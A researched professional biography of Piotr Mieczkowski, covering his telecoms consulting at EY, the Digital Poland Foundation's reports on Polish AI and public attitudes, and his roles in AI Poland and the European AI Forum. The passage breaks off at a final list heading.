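# Piotr Mieczkowski, managing director of the Digital Poland Foundation: a professional biography

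## Telecoms career and the creation of the Digital Poland Foundation, to 2018

Piotr Mieczkowski is a Polish telecoms and technology specialist and the managing director of the Digital Poland Foundation (Fundacja Digital Poland), a non-profit organisation in Warsaw. A group of companies set it up in 2017 to promote digitisation in Poland, and artificial intelligence soon became one of its main subjects. Mieczkowski was still managing director in June 2026, when the Digital Poland Foundation (2026) announced its management board for the coming year, chaired by Michał Boni, a former minister of administration and digitisation. Before the foundation, Mieczkowski worked for telecoms companies and as a consultant to them.

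The foundation is separate from the Digital Poland Association (Związek Cyfrowa Polska), an electronics and IT trade association led by Michał Kanownik. Their English names differ by one word and both organisations comment on technology policy, so readers of translated news can easily attribute one's statements to the other. The Polish names are easier to tell apart because the foundation keeps the English words "Digital Poland" in Polish, while the association uses "Cyfrowa Polska".

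### Education and employers

The public record of Mieczkowski's career before 2017 is thin. Most of it comes from short biographies of the kind speakers and authors supply about themselves, which name employers without dates or job titles. The one with the most detail on his education is in the Digital Poland Foundation's *Map of the Polish AI* (2019), a survey of Polish AI companies of which Mieczkowski was a main author. That biography lists a master's degree from the Faculty of Management at the University of Warsaw and a master of science degree in electronics and information technology from Warsaw University of Technology, both without years.

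The same biography names six earlier employers: the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBiR), EY, Cyfrowy Polsat, Polkomtel, Orange Polska and Shell Polska. Infoshare's *Piotr Mieczkowski*, a speaker page from a large Polish technology conference, lists the same six in a different order, so neither list can serve as a chronology. Another conference, FGTIME, repeats Infoshare's list in nearly the same words, so it appears to be a shared text rather than independent confirmation.

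Three of the six are in telecoms and television. Cyfrowy Polsat is a satellite pay-television company, and Polkomtel, part of the same group, runs the Plus mobile network. Orange Polska is the former state telephone company, now part of the French Orange group. Around 2015, Orange Polska and Polkomtel had the two largest shares of Poland's fixed and wireless internet subscribers combined, according to the regulator's figures in Converge Digest's *P4, operating as Play*. Shell Polska, the oil company's Polish arm, is presumably why the 2019 biography lists energy among Mieczkowski's industries.

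EY, formerly Ernst & Young, is an accounting and consulting firm. NCBiR is a state agency that gives grants for research and development. In the 2019 survey, Piotr Pietrzak, then chief technology officer of IBM Poland, described NCBiR as the leading institution for AI companies seeking money outside the capital markets. Mieczkowski's connection with the agency is unclear, because Infoshare lists it both as a former employer and as a body for which he did project work.

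Infoshare credits him with more than 20 years in technology, media and telecommunications (TMT), on a page that lists a May 2025 talk among his past appearances. An earlier version of the page gives "nearly 20 years". Allowing for rounding, these figures put his start in the sector around 2005.

### Consulting at EY: spectrum and roaming

Dated evidence of Mieczkowski's work exists for only one employer, EY. In April 2016, Wirtualnemedia.pl's *T-Mobile* (2016) described him as a telecommunications expert in EY's business consulting department and quoted him on a dispute over radio frequencies.

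The dispute concerned the 800 MHz band, which mobile operators want because low-frequency signals travel far and pass through walls. The Polish state had auctioned it in 2015 in five blocks, A to E, each 5 MHz wide in each direction. Orange won A and B, T-Mobile won C, and P4, the operator of the Play network, won D. NetNet won E with a bid of 2.05 billion zloty and then withdrew. T-Mobile had made the next-highest bid, 2.02 billion, and so stood to receive E. But Play's block D would then have separated T-Mobile's two blocks. T-Mobile wanted to take C and D and leave E to Play, and it commissioned a study from EY to support its case.

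EY compared three arrangements and recommended the one T-Mobile favoured. Mieczkowski explained the reasoning at a press conference on 4 April 2016, according to Gazeta Wyborcza's *Still without compromise* (2016). A network's top speed depends on the width of its spectrum block. An operator with 10 MHz could offer up to 70 megabits per second over LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, and one with 5 MHz about half that. No standard yet existed for joining two separate blocks inside the 800 MHz band, so an operator with two would get no more speed than from one.

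The experts also argued that separating Orange's and T-Mobile's frequency blocks would raise costs. The two operators shared masts through a joint company, and the transmitters then on sale could not cover a range wider than 20 MHz. Without adjacent blocks, the operators would have to double their equipment and strengthen or add masts. The experts estimated that this would cost the industry up to 1 billion zloty extra.

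Play was not persuaded by the EY report and responded that the quarrel was really about money. Its chief executive, Jørgen Bang-Jensen, had already written that NetNet's withdrawal had legally "contaminated" block E. Polkomtel, another of Mieczkowski's employers, had been pushing a different plan since early 2014, a common 800 MHz network for all operators, according to Polsat Plus Group's *Decision regarding investments in further network development*.

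The regulator also used this engineering argument. In an allocation of the band after T-Mobile's selection for block E, the president of UKE, the Office of Electronic Communications, held that an operator with two reservations should get adjacent ones, forming a continuous 10 MHz. This does not show that the EY study influenced the decision. Mieczkowski was presenting evidence for a paying client with a large stake in the outcome, and the press reports establish at most that EY trusted him to explain a technical case in public.

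*Co kraj to obyczaj* (roughly "other countries, other customs"), an EY presentation dated 5 June 2017, lists him on its contact page under a more senior-sounding title, *dyrektor* (director). Ten days later, the European Union's "Roam Like At Home" rules took full effect, and customers abroad began to pay domestic prices for calls and data.

The presentation mostly estimates who would lose under the new rules. Poles travelled and worked abroad far more than foreigners did in Poland. In 2015 Poles spent 123 million person-days on holiday abroad, while foreigners spent 15 million on holiday in Poland. Polish operators also charged little at home, earning about six euros per customer, nearly 60% below the average for the European Economic Area. Under the rules, they would charge travellers those low prices while paying foreign networks wholesale rates up to five times the Polish ones. EY estimated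 that a typical Polish operator with its own network would lose 180 million zloty of revenue and 55 million zloty of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation if it did nothing in response.

Operators across Europe were responding in ways that ranged from raising prices to switching roaming off. EY concluded that a measure meant to build a single telecoms market had instead produced a different reaction in each country. This is an industry consultant's view of a consumer rule. EY calculated that retail prices for roaming calls had fallen by 92% since 2007 under the earlier regulations, but its presentation treats that mainly as a cost to operators.

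### Clients, regulators and the way into public policy

Infoshare credits Mieczkowski with more than 35 completed projects. The clients it names are Orange, Saudi Telecom Company and its subsidiary Solutions by STC, the Emirati group e&, Telenor, T-Mobile and its parent Deutsche Telekom, UPC and its long-time owner Liberty Global, Netia, Multimedia Polska and Vodafone. The earlier and later versions of the page give the same figure, so it probably covers finished consulting work rather than a running total. No outside source confirms the number, and apart from the T-Mobile study, it is unclear which projects he did for which clients or in what role.

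The page also says he worked for five regulators, UKE (Poland), NMHH (Hungary), GNCC (Georgia), SPRK (Latvia) and RRT (Lithuania). His other clients on the public side were Poland's Ministry of Digitalisation and two industry chambers, KIGEiT (the National Chamber of Commerce for Electronics and Telecommunications) and PIIT, which represents IT and telecoms companies.

A telecoms regulator is a public office that sets the terms on which operators compete. The Polish Telecommunications Law of the time covered the regulation of telecoms markets, the basic service that everyone must be able to get, users' privacy, and the management of frequencies and telephone numbers (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2016). In practice, the regulator decides who may use which part of the spectrum and what one operator may charge another for delivering a call. It can also require a company that dominates a market to open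 its network to competitors.

The sums are large, as the 800 MHz auction shows, and the results affect ordinary customers. *Podsumowanie kadencji Magdaleny Gaj Prezesa Urzędu Komunikacji Elektronicznej* (2016), a summary by the Polish office UKE of Gaj's term as its president, lists among the achievements a rise in new high-speed internet connections from 66,029 to 2,687,352. It puts average spending on a mobile phone in 2015 at 49 zloty.

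This work is closely related to public policy. The roaming rules allowed an operator to ask its national regulator for permission to add surcharges if its losses exceeded 3% of its mobile earnings. The operator has to model the rule's effect on its business to apply, and the regulator has to check that model. A ministry that wants to change the rule needs a similar estimate for the whole country. A consultant who has done these calculations for operators can do them for officials, and Infoshare lists the development of public policy for new technologies as part of Mieczkowski's experience. Working for operators also accustoms a consultant to seeing regulation from the side of the companies that pay for the analysis. Mieczkowski has had clients on both sides, though more of those named are operators than public bodies.

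### The founding of the Digital Poland Foundation

On 5 June 2017, the date on the roaming presentation, MCI Capital's *Six innovative companies established Digital Poland Foundation* (2017) announced the organisation that Mieczkowski would later run. The six founders were MCI Capital, which invests in technology companies; Dirlango, the company of the internet entrepreneur Łukasz Wejchert; Ghelamco, a Belgian property developer; Grupa Onet-RAS Polska, the publisher of the Onet news portal; the drug maker Polpharma; and T-Mobile Polska. T-Mobile, the only telecoms operator in the group, had commissioned the EY study a year earlier, but nothing on record connects that study with Mieczkowski's later move.

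The founders modelled the foundation on Digital Switzerland, an initiative that had brought companies, regional governments and universities together since 2015. Its creator, Marc Walder, was chief executive of the Swiss publisher Ringier, which part-owned the Onet group. Onet's chief executive, Aleksander Kutela, became the foundation's first president. The Swiss idea therefore came to Poland at least partly through a media company with owners in both countries.

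There had been public contact before the launch. The Polish-Swiss Chamber of Commerce's *Polish-Swiss Innovation Day* (2017), the programme for a conference in Warsaw on 23 May, lists Kutela on a panel about how to join the leading digital economies, with Digital Switzerland's president, Christian Wenger, and an adviser to Poland's minister of digital affairs.

The launch took place in Kraków at Impact'17, a business and technology conference that ran from 31 May to 1 June, according to the British Council's *impact '17 4.0 Economy* (2017). Walder was the special guest and sat on a panel with Kutela, Wejchert and Tomasz Czechowicz, the founder of MCI Capital. The organisers had confirmed several members of the Polish government as speakers, including Mateusz Morawiecki and the minister of digital affairs, Anna Streżyńska, so policy-makers were likely to notice the new foundation. A sister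 organisation, the Digital Serbia Foundation, started at about the same time, and the founders spoke of a European network of such bodies.

Kutela said at the time that Poland should make the most of digital change and strengthen its place among the world's innovative economies. The plan was to cooperate with leading centres abroad, promote Poland internationally, and build an "ecosystem" modelled on Silicon Valley, London or Zurich, with companies, investors and researchers close enough to work together. By 2019 the foundation described its role more briefly, saying that it "turns digital challenges into opportunities for the Polish economy".

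Both versions are broad, and neither commits the foundation to a particular law or policy. The European Commission's website on digital training, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, is more specific. Its entry *Digital Poland Foundation* describes a non-profit that works on artificial intelligence, financial technology, e-health, blockchain and cloud computing through groups led by its member companies. A longer entry on the same site, *Digital Poland*, lists the foundation's funding as private. Members such as T-Mobile, Microsoft and Visa sell digital services, so they stand to gain from the digitisation that the foundation promotes.

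### Council, board and managing director

The members steer the foundation through a council that meets four times a year. According to the foundation's *Foundation structure*, the council consists of the chief executives of the "strategic founders" and "strategic partners", each of whom sponsors at least one initiative. "Strategic founder" is the title for a main member company, including some that were not among the original six, such as Visa and the law firm Baker McKenzie, which both hold it today. The council also has a say in who leads the foundation. In 2026 the supervisory board, apparently the same body under another name, re-elected Boni as chair of the management board.

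The management board and a small operational team run the foundation day to day. Each board member covers a field, such as finance, law, digital education or international cooperation, and the Digital Poland Foundation's announcement (2024) lists Mieczkowski's as management. The structure page names a member company for several of his board colleagues, including Polpharma for the finance chief and T-Mobile for the board member for digital education. It lists Mieczkowski and Boni with only the foundation.

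A third group, the programme board, meets monthly and consists of the people whom member companies assign to lead particular initiatives. The managing director therefore has to combine the wishes of the council, which meets quarterly, and the programme board's projects into the work of one organisation, although he does not chair the board he belongs to. This describes the present arrangement; the 2017 announcement mentions only one officer, a president.

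Mieczkowski does not appear in that announcement. The EY presentation of the same date still lists him as a director at EY, so he most likely joined the foundation after its launch. Neither the foundation's pages nor the speaker profiles give the date of his appointment as managing director or show who appointed him.

The first signs of a link between Mieczkowski and the foundation date from 2018. On 23 May he took part in an Infoshare panel on AI in Poland and on Poles who work in AI. In July the Digital Poland Foundation's *Przegląd Strategii Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji na Świecie* (2018), a review of national AI strategies with a foreword by Kutela, credited him and Nell Przybylska with typesetting, without mentioning an employer. The 2019 survey of AI companies gave them the same credit, with "Digital Poland Foundation" after both names.

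## Reports on Polish AI, 5G and public attitudes, from 2018

From 2018 the foundation published a series of reports on artificial intelligence and on how Poles see new technology. Mieczkowski typeset the first report, was a main author of two surveys of AI companies, and edited the 2023 edition of a yearly opinion survey. He also wrote and spoke about 5G mobile networks.

### Mapping Polish AI companies

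The 2018 review of national AI strategies covered nine countries. The Digital Poland Foundation scored each strategy from one to five on eight criteria, including funding, education and how well the country had identified its AI companies and skills. It rated the documents from France, the United States, China, Japan and Finland highest and found those from the United Arab Emirates the most general. The foundation wanted Poland to write a strategy too, and observed that most governments had first assessed their companies, skills and gaps. It is unclear whether Mieczkowski contributed to this argument.

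*Map of the Polish AI* (2019) was an attempt to take stock of Poland's AI industry. Three ministries were working on a national AI strategy, and the Digital Poland Foundation argued that planning one well required thorough knowledge of the industry. The foundation also intended the report for investors, who had often asked it about Polish AI companies. Mieczkowski wrote the report with Łukasz Borowiecki, an economist who had also been a consultant at EY and had co-founded the data science company 10 Senses.

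More than 160 companies completed the survey in October 2018. The report put the number of companies developing AI in Poland at more than 260. Twenty experts commented on the results, five of them from companies that belonged to the foundation.

Half of the companies in the industry had introduced AI in the previous two years, and over half had AI teams of five people or fewer. Of the companies, 43% were based in Warsaw. Some 73% earned at least part of their revenue from clients abroad, and 33% earned most of it from them.

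The experts disagreed about what the export figures meant. Katarzyna Ludka, AI director at the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska, took them as a sign of an immature home market. Piotr Surma, chief executive of the AI company Applica.ai, worried instead that Polish companies relied too much on domestic clients, since only a third earned most of their money abroad. The authors were closer to Ludka's view and urged the government and the big state-owned companies to create more demand. They also noted that AI services, like other digital products, benefit from economies of scale, which gives any supplier a reason to look for customers abroad.

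The most common obstacle to AI projects, named by 41% of the companies, was clients' poor understanding of their own needs. Lack of suitable data came next, at 38%, and only 26% named cost. The survey covered the sellers but not their customers, and a company that struggles to sell may blame the buyer's ignorance when its product is unproven or too expensive. Tomasz Wesołowski, chief executive of Edward.ai, gave an account closer to the buyers' view. He wrote that clients gladly talked about AI but would invest only in proven projects with a clear business value.

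### The 2021 survey

*State of Polish AI 2021* (Borowiecki and Mieczkowski, 2021) surveyed more than 200 organisations in January and February 2021. The respondents were a broader mix than before, including scientific institutions (16%) and AI teams inside larger corporations (11%). The report also used Eurostat and other data to compare Poland with the rest of the European Union.

Warsaw's share was now 46%. Nearly 40% of AI companies earned a significant part of their AI revenue abroad. The 73% in the earlier survey is not comparable because it counted companies with any foreign revenue. Some 44% of AI teams said potential clients were often not ready to invest, and 39% had difficulty turning a trial project into a working product. Among companies, 61% said Polish public institutions were hard to work with, and 38% said the same of foreign ones.

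The European comparison does not depend on the sellers' opinions. Only 6% of large Polish companies used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. This was one of the lowest shares in the EU, although other countries in the region did little better. Yet Poland had 4% of the EU's AI specialists, the seventh-largest share and the largest in Central and Eastern Europe. The 2019 complaint about weak demand at home probably had some basis, since the country had people who could build AI but few large companies that used it.

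The Polish government had adopted an AI policy in January 2021. Respondents who had read it tended to like it but said it lacked clear goals, assigned responsibilities and a budget. Borowiecki and Mieczkowski recommended adding all three. They also wanted higher pay for scientists, a public bank of labelled data such as ultrasound results, and automation grants of 300,000 zloty for smaller companies.

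Some of the recommendations would have helped the foundation itself. One was for state support for organisations that promote Polish companies abroad, with the foundation's website, aipoland.org, as an example. Another was for the government to support the Digital Festival, the education event at which the foundation presents its opinion surveys.

Both company surveys describe the market before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI in Poland came mostly from specialist suppliers. In 2019 the most common application was image processing and recognition, which 62% of the companies worked on.

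### The case for 5G

Mieczkowski's writing on 5G was closer to his earlier career. He wrote the chapter on standards and rollout worldwide for *5G Szanse Zagrożenia Wyzwania* ("5G: opportunities, threats, challenges"), a report by Felici, García Rodríguez and colleagues for the Kosciuszko Institute, a Polish think tank. The report was published in 2023 or earlier.

He argued for 5G to a more general audience in an online chat with readers of the Polish Press Agency's local-government service. The chat was a friendly setting for an advocate of new networks. It was part of an information campaign called "5G – Infrastructure of the future", whose expert partner was PIIT, the IT and telecoms chamber that Mieczkowski's conference biography lists among his clients.

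The date of the chat is uncertain. The local news site miedziowefakty.pl reposted an undated summary. Mieczkowski said the state had not yet released the 3.4–3.8 GHz frequencies for 5G, and he expected Poles to feel the benefits in two or three years. According to the summary, he also predicted driverless public transport in Polish cities by 2020, which would place the chat in 2020 at the latest, unless the year is a misprint.

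He mainly argued that smaller towns would gain more from 5G than large cities, which already had fairly good mobile networks. Better connections would make it easier to work and study remotely. Many Poles live outside the big cities, and he did not expect operators to be able to lay optical fibre everywhere.

A technical annex, Digital Poland's *Krótka opowieść o społeczeństwie 5.0* ("A short story about Society 5.0"), helps to show how far this argument goes. The annex is undated and credits the foundation as a body. It describes two bands that matter here:

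- The 700 MHz band, like the 800 MHz band auctioned in 2015, has a long reach. But all the operators together have only 30 MHz to share, enough for good voice calls, sensors and occasional data.
- The band around 3.5 GHz has room for channels of up to 100 MHz per operator. Operators need it for capacity in crowded places such as city centres and stations.

A village is therefore likely to get better coverage well before it gets speeds near 20 gigabits per second, the 5G peak given in the annex. Mieczkowski said in the chat that the 700 MHz band was still unavailable because of Poland's position next to Russia. With 5G, operators can avoid laying fibre to each house, but they still need it at the busiest masts. According to the annex, nearly every mast that has to carry more than 10 gigabits per second should have a fibre connection. Mieczkowski's claim about smaller towns is most convincing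 for ordinary connections where the existing network is poor.

One reader feared that 5G would bring more surveillance. Mieczkowski replied that telecoms networks are very secure and that spying mostly happens through applications. He said he would not be afraid of an ordinary phone as long as the owner did not install too many apps and was careful about incoming messages. This is practical advice for someone worried about being hacked, but it does not address whether a government should trust the companies that supply the network equipment. The Kosciuszko Institute report has chapters on the largest manufacturers and on cybersecurity law.

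Readers also asked about unemployment. Mieczkowski called automation a "blessing" for a country that is losing population, as it is for Japan. If the number of workers falls, machines can do some of the work that would otherwise go undone. This argument is about the country as a whole, though, and a clerk whose job disappears does not benefit directly from a shortage of nurses or drivers.

### Society 5.0 and the yearly survey

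The comparison with Japan comes from Society 5.0, an idea the foundation promotes. The Japanese government adopted it in a 2016 plan for a society that uses AI, robots and connected sensors to join the digital and physical worlds closely and deal with problems such as ageing and scarce energy. The foundation argues that Poland has similar problems, with an ageing population, few births and heavy dependence on coal.

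Since 2019 the foundation has surveyed Poles every year on whether they are willing to use such technologies. The fifth edition of the survey report, *Technologia w służbie społeczeństwu* (2023) ("Technology in the service of society"), names Mieczkowski as its editor and has three forewords, one of them generated by ChatGPT. It combines the regular telephone survey with a separate survey on AI, that year's special topic. Both surveys were designed to represent the Polish population.

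The regular survey sorts people by their attitude to technology:

| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 57% | 63% | 56% |
| Moderate optimists | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 11% | 10% | 23% |

News coverage focused on the fall in the share of optimists from 63% to 56%, which only returned it to about its 2021 level. The rise in the share of sceptics was more unusual, since it more than doubled in a year after barely changing the year before.

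Respondents were divided on AI, with 24% seeing more benefits than risks, 27% more risks than benefits, and 35% an even balance. A quarter wanted work on AI halted, while 29% opposed a halt. A third wanted work in Poland to speed up, which some news reports described only as support for "continuing" it. Around 40% had no opinion on these questions. Respondents were more pessimistic about jobs, with 42% expecting AI to destroy more than it created and 18% expecting a good effect on the labour market.

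Some 46% of respondents wanted the EU to regulate AI more strictly even if Europe fell behind and came to depend on the United States and China. Only 13% disagreed, and 41% had no view.

Mieczkowski offered two explanations when he presented the results. The first was that the media noise and controversy after ChatGPT's release had made attitudes to AI less positive. The timing fits, and the share of people who feared the effects of robots and AI rose to 54%. But two yearly surveys can show only that opinion changed between them, not why. The detailed questions on trust in AI were part of the 2023 special topic, so they do not show whether trust had fallen since 2022.

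Other results make a single cause less likely. Willingness to use something new fell most, by 12 percentage points, for plant-based and similar meat substitutes, which are unrelated to ChatGPT. Digital Poland suggested that a different media campaign might have caused this fall. Over the same year, willingness to use nuclear power rose by 8 points and telemedicine by 11. A better test of Mieczkowski's explanation would be to follow the same people over time and compare those who saw a lot of AI news with those who saw little.

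His second explanation was that knowledge of AI raises acceptance, so there was room for education. To measure knowledge, the foundation showed respondents 12 applications without telling them that all 12 used AI. On that basis, it classed 55% of respondents as knowing what AI is. Only 8% of this group opposed the technology, compared with 15% of the whole population.

People who know more about AI do approve of it more, but either could cause the other. People who already like technology are more likely to learn about it, and age or education may affect both knowledge and approval. Still, the informed group was more likely to fear that AI would take their own job or a relative's, and to think existing law inadequate. In that group, 44% objected to AI companies training systems freely on other people's online content, against 32% of the less informed. A public education campaign might therefore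 increase both the number of AI users and the demand for rules.

The seventh edition, in October 2025, was about connectivity. It found that 76% of Poles consider connectivity as critical as electricity and water. Digital Poland's press release, *Dla 76% Polaków łączność jest tak samo krytyczna jak prąd i woda*, quotes Michał Boni on behalf of the foundation and does not mention Mieczkowski. Nearly 70% of respondents were positive or moderately positive about digitisation, 6 points more than in the previous edition. The two optimistic groups had totalled 76% in 2023, so if the categories are the same, the recovery was only partial. Among respondents, 57% feared that AI and robots would threaten jobs.

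The most politically useful result was that 68% of respondents wanted technology giants from outside Europe to help pay for Polish networks. The reason given in the release is that these companies benefit from the networks. If the question included that reason, it would have encouraged respondents to agree, but the release does not give the exact wording or the sample size.

Telecoms operators would gain from such payments, and they help to fund the foundation. T-Mobile Polska, one of its founders, co-produced the 2025 survey, and the cable operator UPC was on the 2019 list of members. This does not make the result false, and not all the members have the same interests. Microsoft, also on that list, is one of the non-European giants that might have to pay. The Digital Poland release also includes a finding less convenient for operators, that only 29% of Poles saw complicated regulation as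 a serious problem for the sector.

### Mieczkowski on AI risk and regulation

The survey answers on halting or regulating AI are the public's views. It is unclear where Mieczkowski stands on a pause in AI development or on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The summary of the 2023 survey he edited mentions the Act as one possible reason why acceptance of AI biometrics had fallen by 8 points, but that mention does not evaluate the law.

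His closest known writing on the subject is from May 2019, before the European Commission proposed the Act. *Iloraz sztucznej inteligencji* ("The AI quotient"; Marczuk, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2019) discusses policy for AI in Poland and the EU's early initiatives. Mieczkowski wrote the policy chapter with Piotr Marczuk of Microsoft Polska, which had commissioned the report. All the companies it presents as examples were Microsoft partners that used Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

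The policy chapter warns of two opposite mistakes. A country could fail to protect its citizens, or it could regulate so heavily that its companies become less competitive and innovative. As an example of the second, the authors cite the EU's special legal protection for databases, which they say limits the data available for AI. They also list dangers from the technology itself and from the people who use it:

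- unrepresentative data could lead to unfair treatment of some groups;
- a state could use AI to control parts of citizens' lives beyond its proper role in a democracy;
- companies and governments could treat ethics as a slogan while weakening the laws that protect people.

These are concerns about fairness, state power and competitiveness. The chapter does not list loss of human control over advanced AI among its main barriers.

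Marczuk and colleagues went further than voluntary promises, proposing ethical standards that outsiders could check and a formal impact assessment for every government use of AI. They also called for a public institution, modelled on Britain's data ethics centre, to monitor ethical standards and identify where new regulation was needed. The next chapter, on the EU, has a section on facial recognition headed "When regulation is needed".

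It is hard to tell how much of this was Mieczkowski's own opinion. The recommendations came from roundtables that the foundation organised with Microsoft and Centrum Cyfrowe, another Polish non-profit. People from business, science, public administration and civil society took part, under a rule against attributing opinions to individual participants.

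## AI Poland, industry bodies and government advice, 2025 and 2026

By the end of summer 2025, Mieczkowski held several posts in trade bodies alongside his job at the foundation. The most visible is president of AI Poland, a group of companies, non-profits and advisers that work with artificial intelligence. AI Poland is a section of KIGEiT, the electronics and telecoms chamber that his conference biography lists among his clients.

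### The founding of AI Poland

In June 2025 the foundation itself joined KIGEiT, which it calls the oldest and largest chamber of its kind in Poland, with more than 216 members. Announcing the move, the foundation described Polish innovation as fragmented and promised joint European projects, credible research for public policy and work against false stories about "deadly 5G networks". It also promised to support independent non-profits on addictive social media algorithms, "dark patterns" (designs that trick users into choices) and children's access to unsuitable content. Some technology companies might oppose new rules on those subjects, which could put the foundation at odds with other members of the chamber.

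AI Poland followed the same month in Gdańsk, around the 11th conference of the European AI Forum, a Belgium-based federation of national AI associations. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025) dates the conference to 16 June. Digital Poland Foundation's *The 11th edition of the EAIF European AI Forum is behind us* (2025) calls AI Poland an initiative of "more than 40 organisations and public administrations", although the only obvious state body among the full members is the National Institute of Telecommunications (Instytut Łączności). Two other state bodies, the Central Informatics Centre (COI) and the research institute NASK, are observers.

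The Digital Poland Foundation lists 41 founding members. Several build AI products, including Synerise, Nomagic, VoiceLab.ai and the SpeakLeash Foundation, which develops the Polish language model Bielik with the academic computing centre Cyfronet. Law firms, consultants, trainers and the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska also joined.

Four members are telecoms companies: Orange Polska, T-Mobile Polska, Netia and Cyfrowy Polsat. Mieczkowski's biography lists all four as former employers or clients. Infoshare, the conference company that publishes the biography, is also a founding member.

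The member list also includes "Piotr Mieczkowski TMT", separately from the foundation. Polish sole traders have to use their own names in the names of their businesses, so this is probably a one-person firm in the TMT sector. His career suggests consulting, but it is unclear what the firm sells or to whom. Several other members also appear to be one-person businesses. One of them, Behende Consulting, carries the name of Przemysław Jurgiel-Żyła, who sits on AI Poland's board.

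That board has nine members, with Mieczkowski as president. The others are Leszek Bukowski, Joanna Chojnacka, Łukasz Kobyliński, Jarosław Królewski, Artur Pruszko, Bartłomiej Szejny, Karolina Sznajder and Jurgiel-Żyła.

AI Poland plans to bring companies together with researchers and officials, teach smaller businesses about AI, help universities adapt their courses and promote Polish products abroad. It also wants to develop technical standards and codes of ethics. It intends to represent the AI sector in Poland and in Brussels, including by lobbying on new laws.

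### The case for joint projects and exports

Mieczkowski gave his reasons in a statement at the launch. He said Polish organisations were already building their own large language models, and the country needed to connect its start-ups, research institutes, corporations and investors. He argued that joint projects, international consortia and faster adoption of AI by business and government would allow Poland "to become a leader in this field". He also said the foundation would help Polish companies sell abroad through the European AI Forum, which he said brought together more than 2,200 AI start-ups from 12 countries.

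This argument is strongest on adoption. The foundation's surveys had already found weak domestic demand, and official figures still support that finding. In 2024, 5.9% of Polish companies with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 13.5% across the EU, according to Eurostat figures in Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, the government's draft AI policy. Only Romania had a lower share. The draft projects that on the existing trend Poland would reach 6.8% by 2030, short of a target of 10%.

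The figures do not show that a new industry group would change this. A company may avoid AI because it lacks data, money or a good use for it, and meeting suppliers at an AI Poland event does not by itself solve any of these problems. Joint projects could help more if they gave hesitant buyers a working example from a similar company. The number of such projects, and of members' sales to new customers, would later be a better measure of AI Poland than the number of organisations that joined.

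Language models are harder to export than most AI products. Bielik's main advantage is its Polish, which matters mostly to customers in Poland. Companies such as Nomagic and Synerise do not depend on the Polish language in the same way, so a European network of AI associations is more likely to be useful to them.

Mieczkowski has since worked on the domestic market for Bielik. On 27 November 2025 he took part in the launch of the Bielik Business Council at a conference in Warsaw attended by more than 600 people. The council is supposed to turn research on the model into commercial uses. The European AI Forum also lists Rafał Brzoska, chief executive of the parcel company InPost, and Magda Dziewguć, head of Google Cloud in Poland, among those at the launch, and describes their involvement as support for "sovereign Polish AI". Advocates of sovereignty usually want Europe to depend less on foreign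 suppliers such as Google, but a cloud company can still benefit from Bielik's success because customers need somewhere to run the model.

### Posts in Poland, Brussels and government

Few of Mieczkowski's posts have a published starting date. Speaker profiles and newsletters only show that he held a post by a certain time.

| Post | First dated evidence | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert to the government's digital affairs committee | By May 2025 | Absent from a later profile |
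| Board member, European AI Forum | By May 2025 | Vice-president by late August 2025 |
| President, AI Poland | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| Board member, KIGEiT | By late August 2025 | Also in his later speaker profile |
| Vice-president, European AI Forum | By late August 2025 | November 2025 |

The European AI Forum elected Mieczkowski vice-president together with Chloé Plédel of the French association Hub France IA. Its president is Daniel Abbou, who runs the German AI Association. The forum reported the election in a newsletter labelled July 2025 that also covers events in late August. By then the federation had ten full member organisations and three associated ones. As vice-president, Mieczkowski attended the Franco-German summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November.

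The federation lobbies on EU law. Around the time of the Gdańsk conference, it published a paper with the German AI Association on the European Commission's plan to spread the use of AI. The two bodies warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in investment and use. They recommended vouchers to help smaller companies pay for computing power, public purchasing that favours European AI, and simpler rules with later deadlines.

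In November the forum welcomed the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would give companies more time to meet the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest duties. The forum was concerned that those duties were still due to apply from August 2026, even though the technical standards companies needed to comply had not appeared.

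Abbou gave the forum's comment on the Omnibus, and the newsletter does not name Mieczkowski as an author of either position. He shares responsibility for the federation's direction as a board member and later vice-president, but that is weaker evidence of his own opinion than a signed text would be. The 2019 policy chapter he co-wrote warned against both too little and too much regulation, whereas the forum's two positions, at least as its newsletter summarises them, mainly concern the burden on companies.

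The government role is the least certain of his posts. An Infoshare profile from before his May 2025 talk says he "supports the creation of digital policies and strategies" as an expert of the Komitet Rady Ministrów do spraw Cyfryzacji, the committee through which ministries coordinate digital policy. The later Infoshare profile omits this role and adds the KIGEiT board seat. He may have stepped down, or someone may have shortened the text to make room. Neither profile says who appointed him, whether the role was paid or which documents he worked on.

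Poland also takes outside advice through a working group on AI known as GRAI. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a group of people from different sectors that has drawn up recommendations on AI policy. The government used GRAI's proposals to prepare its new draft policy. Mieczkowski's profiles do not mention GRAI, and the group's work does not reliably show what experts do for the digital affairs committee.

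### The foundation under Michał Boni

In August 2024 the foundation's council approved Michał Boni to replace Dominika Bettman as chair of the management board. Igor Zacharjasz, a manager at the payments company Visa, succeeded Aleksander Kutela as chair of the council, according to the Digital Poland Foundation (2024). The foundation re-elected Boni in 2025 and June 2026. The same seven people have made up the management board throughout, with Mieczkowski as managing director.

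The Digital Poland Foundation (2025) thanked nine "founders" in July 2025: Baker McKenzie, Fujitsu, Motorola, Polpharma, Ringier Axel Springer Polska, Symfonia, T-Mobile Polska, TVN Warner Bros. Discovery and Visa. Of the six companies that set up the foundation in 2017, the list includes only Polpharma, T-Mobile and the Onet publisher, now listed as Ringier Axel Springer Polska. It does not include MCI Capital, Ghelamco or Dirlango, or Microsoft, which was a member in 2019.

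Lenovo and the mobile operator Play were on a 2024 list but not on this one. The earlier list included partners as well as founders, so they may not have left.

Most of the nine belong to foreign groups, though several of these companies employ many people in Poland. The foundation can still promote Polish technology, but Mieczkowski argues for technological sovereignty while managing an organisation that depends largely on international companies for its money. That position and his funders' interests could conflict over a rule favouring European suppliers in public contracts, which the European AI Forum recommends.

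In June 2026 the Digital Poland Foundation set out three areas of work for the coming year:

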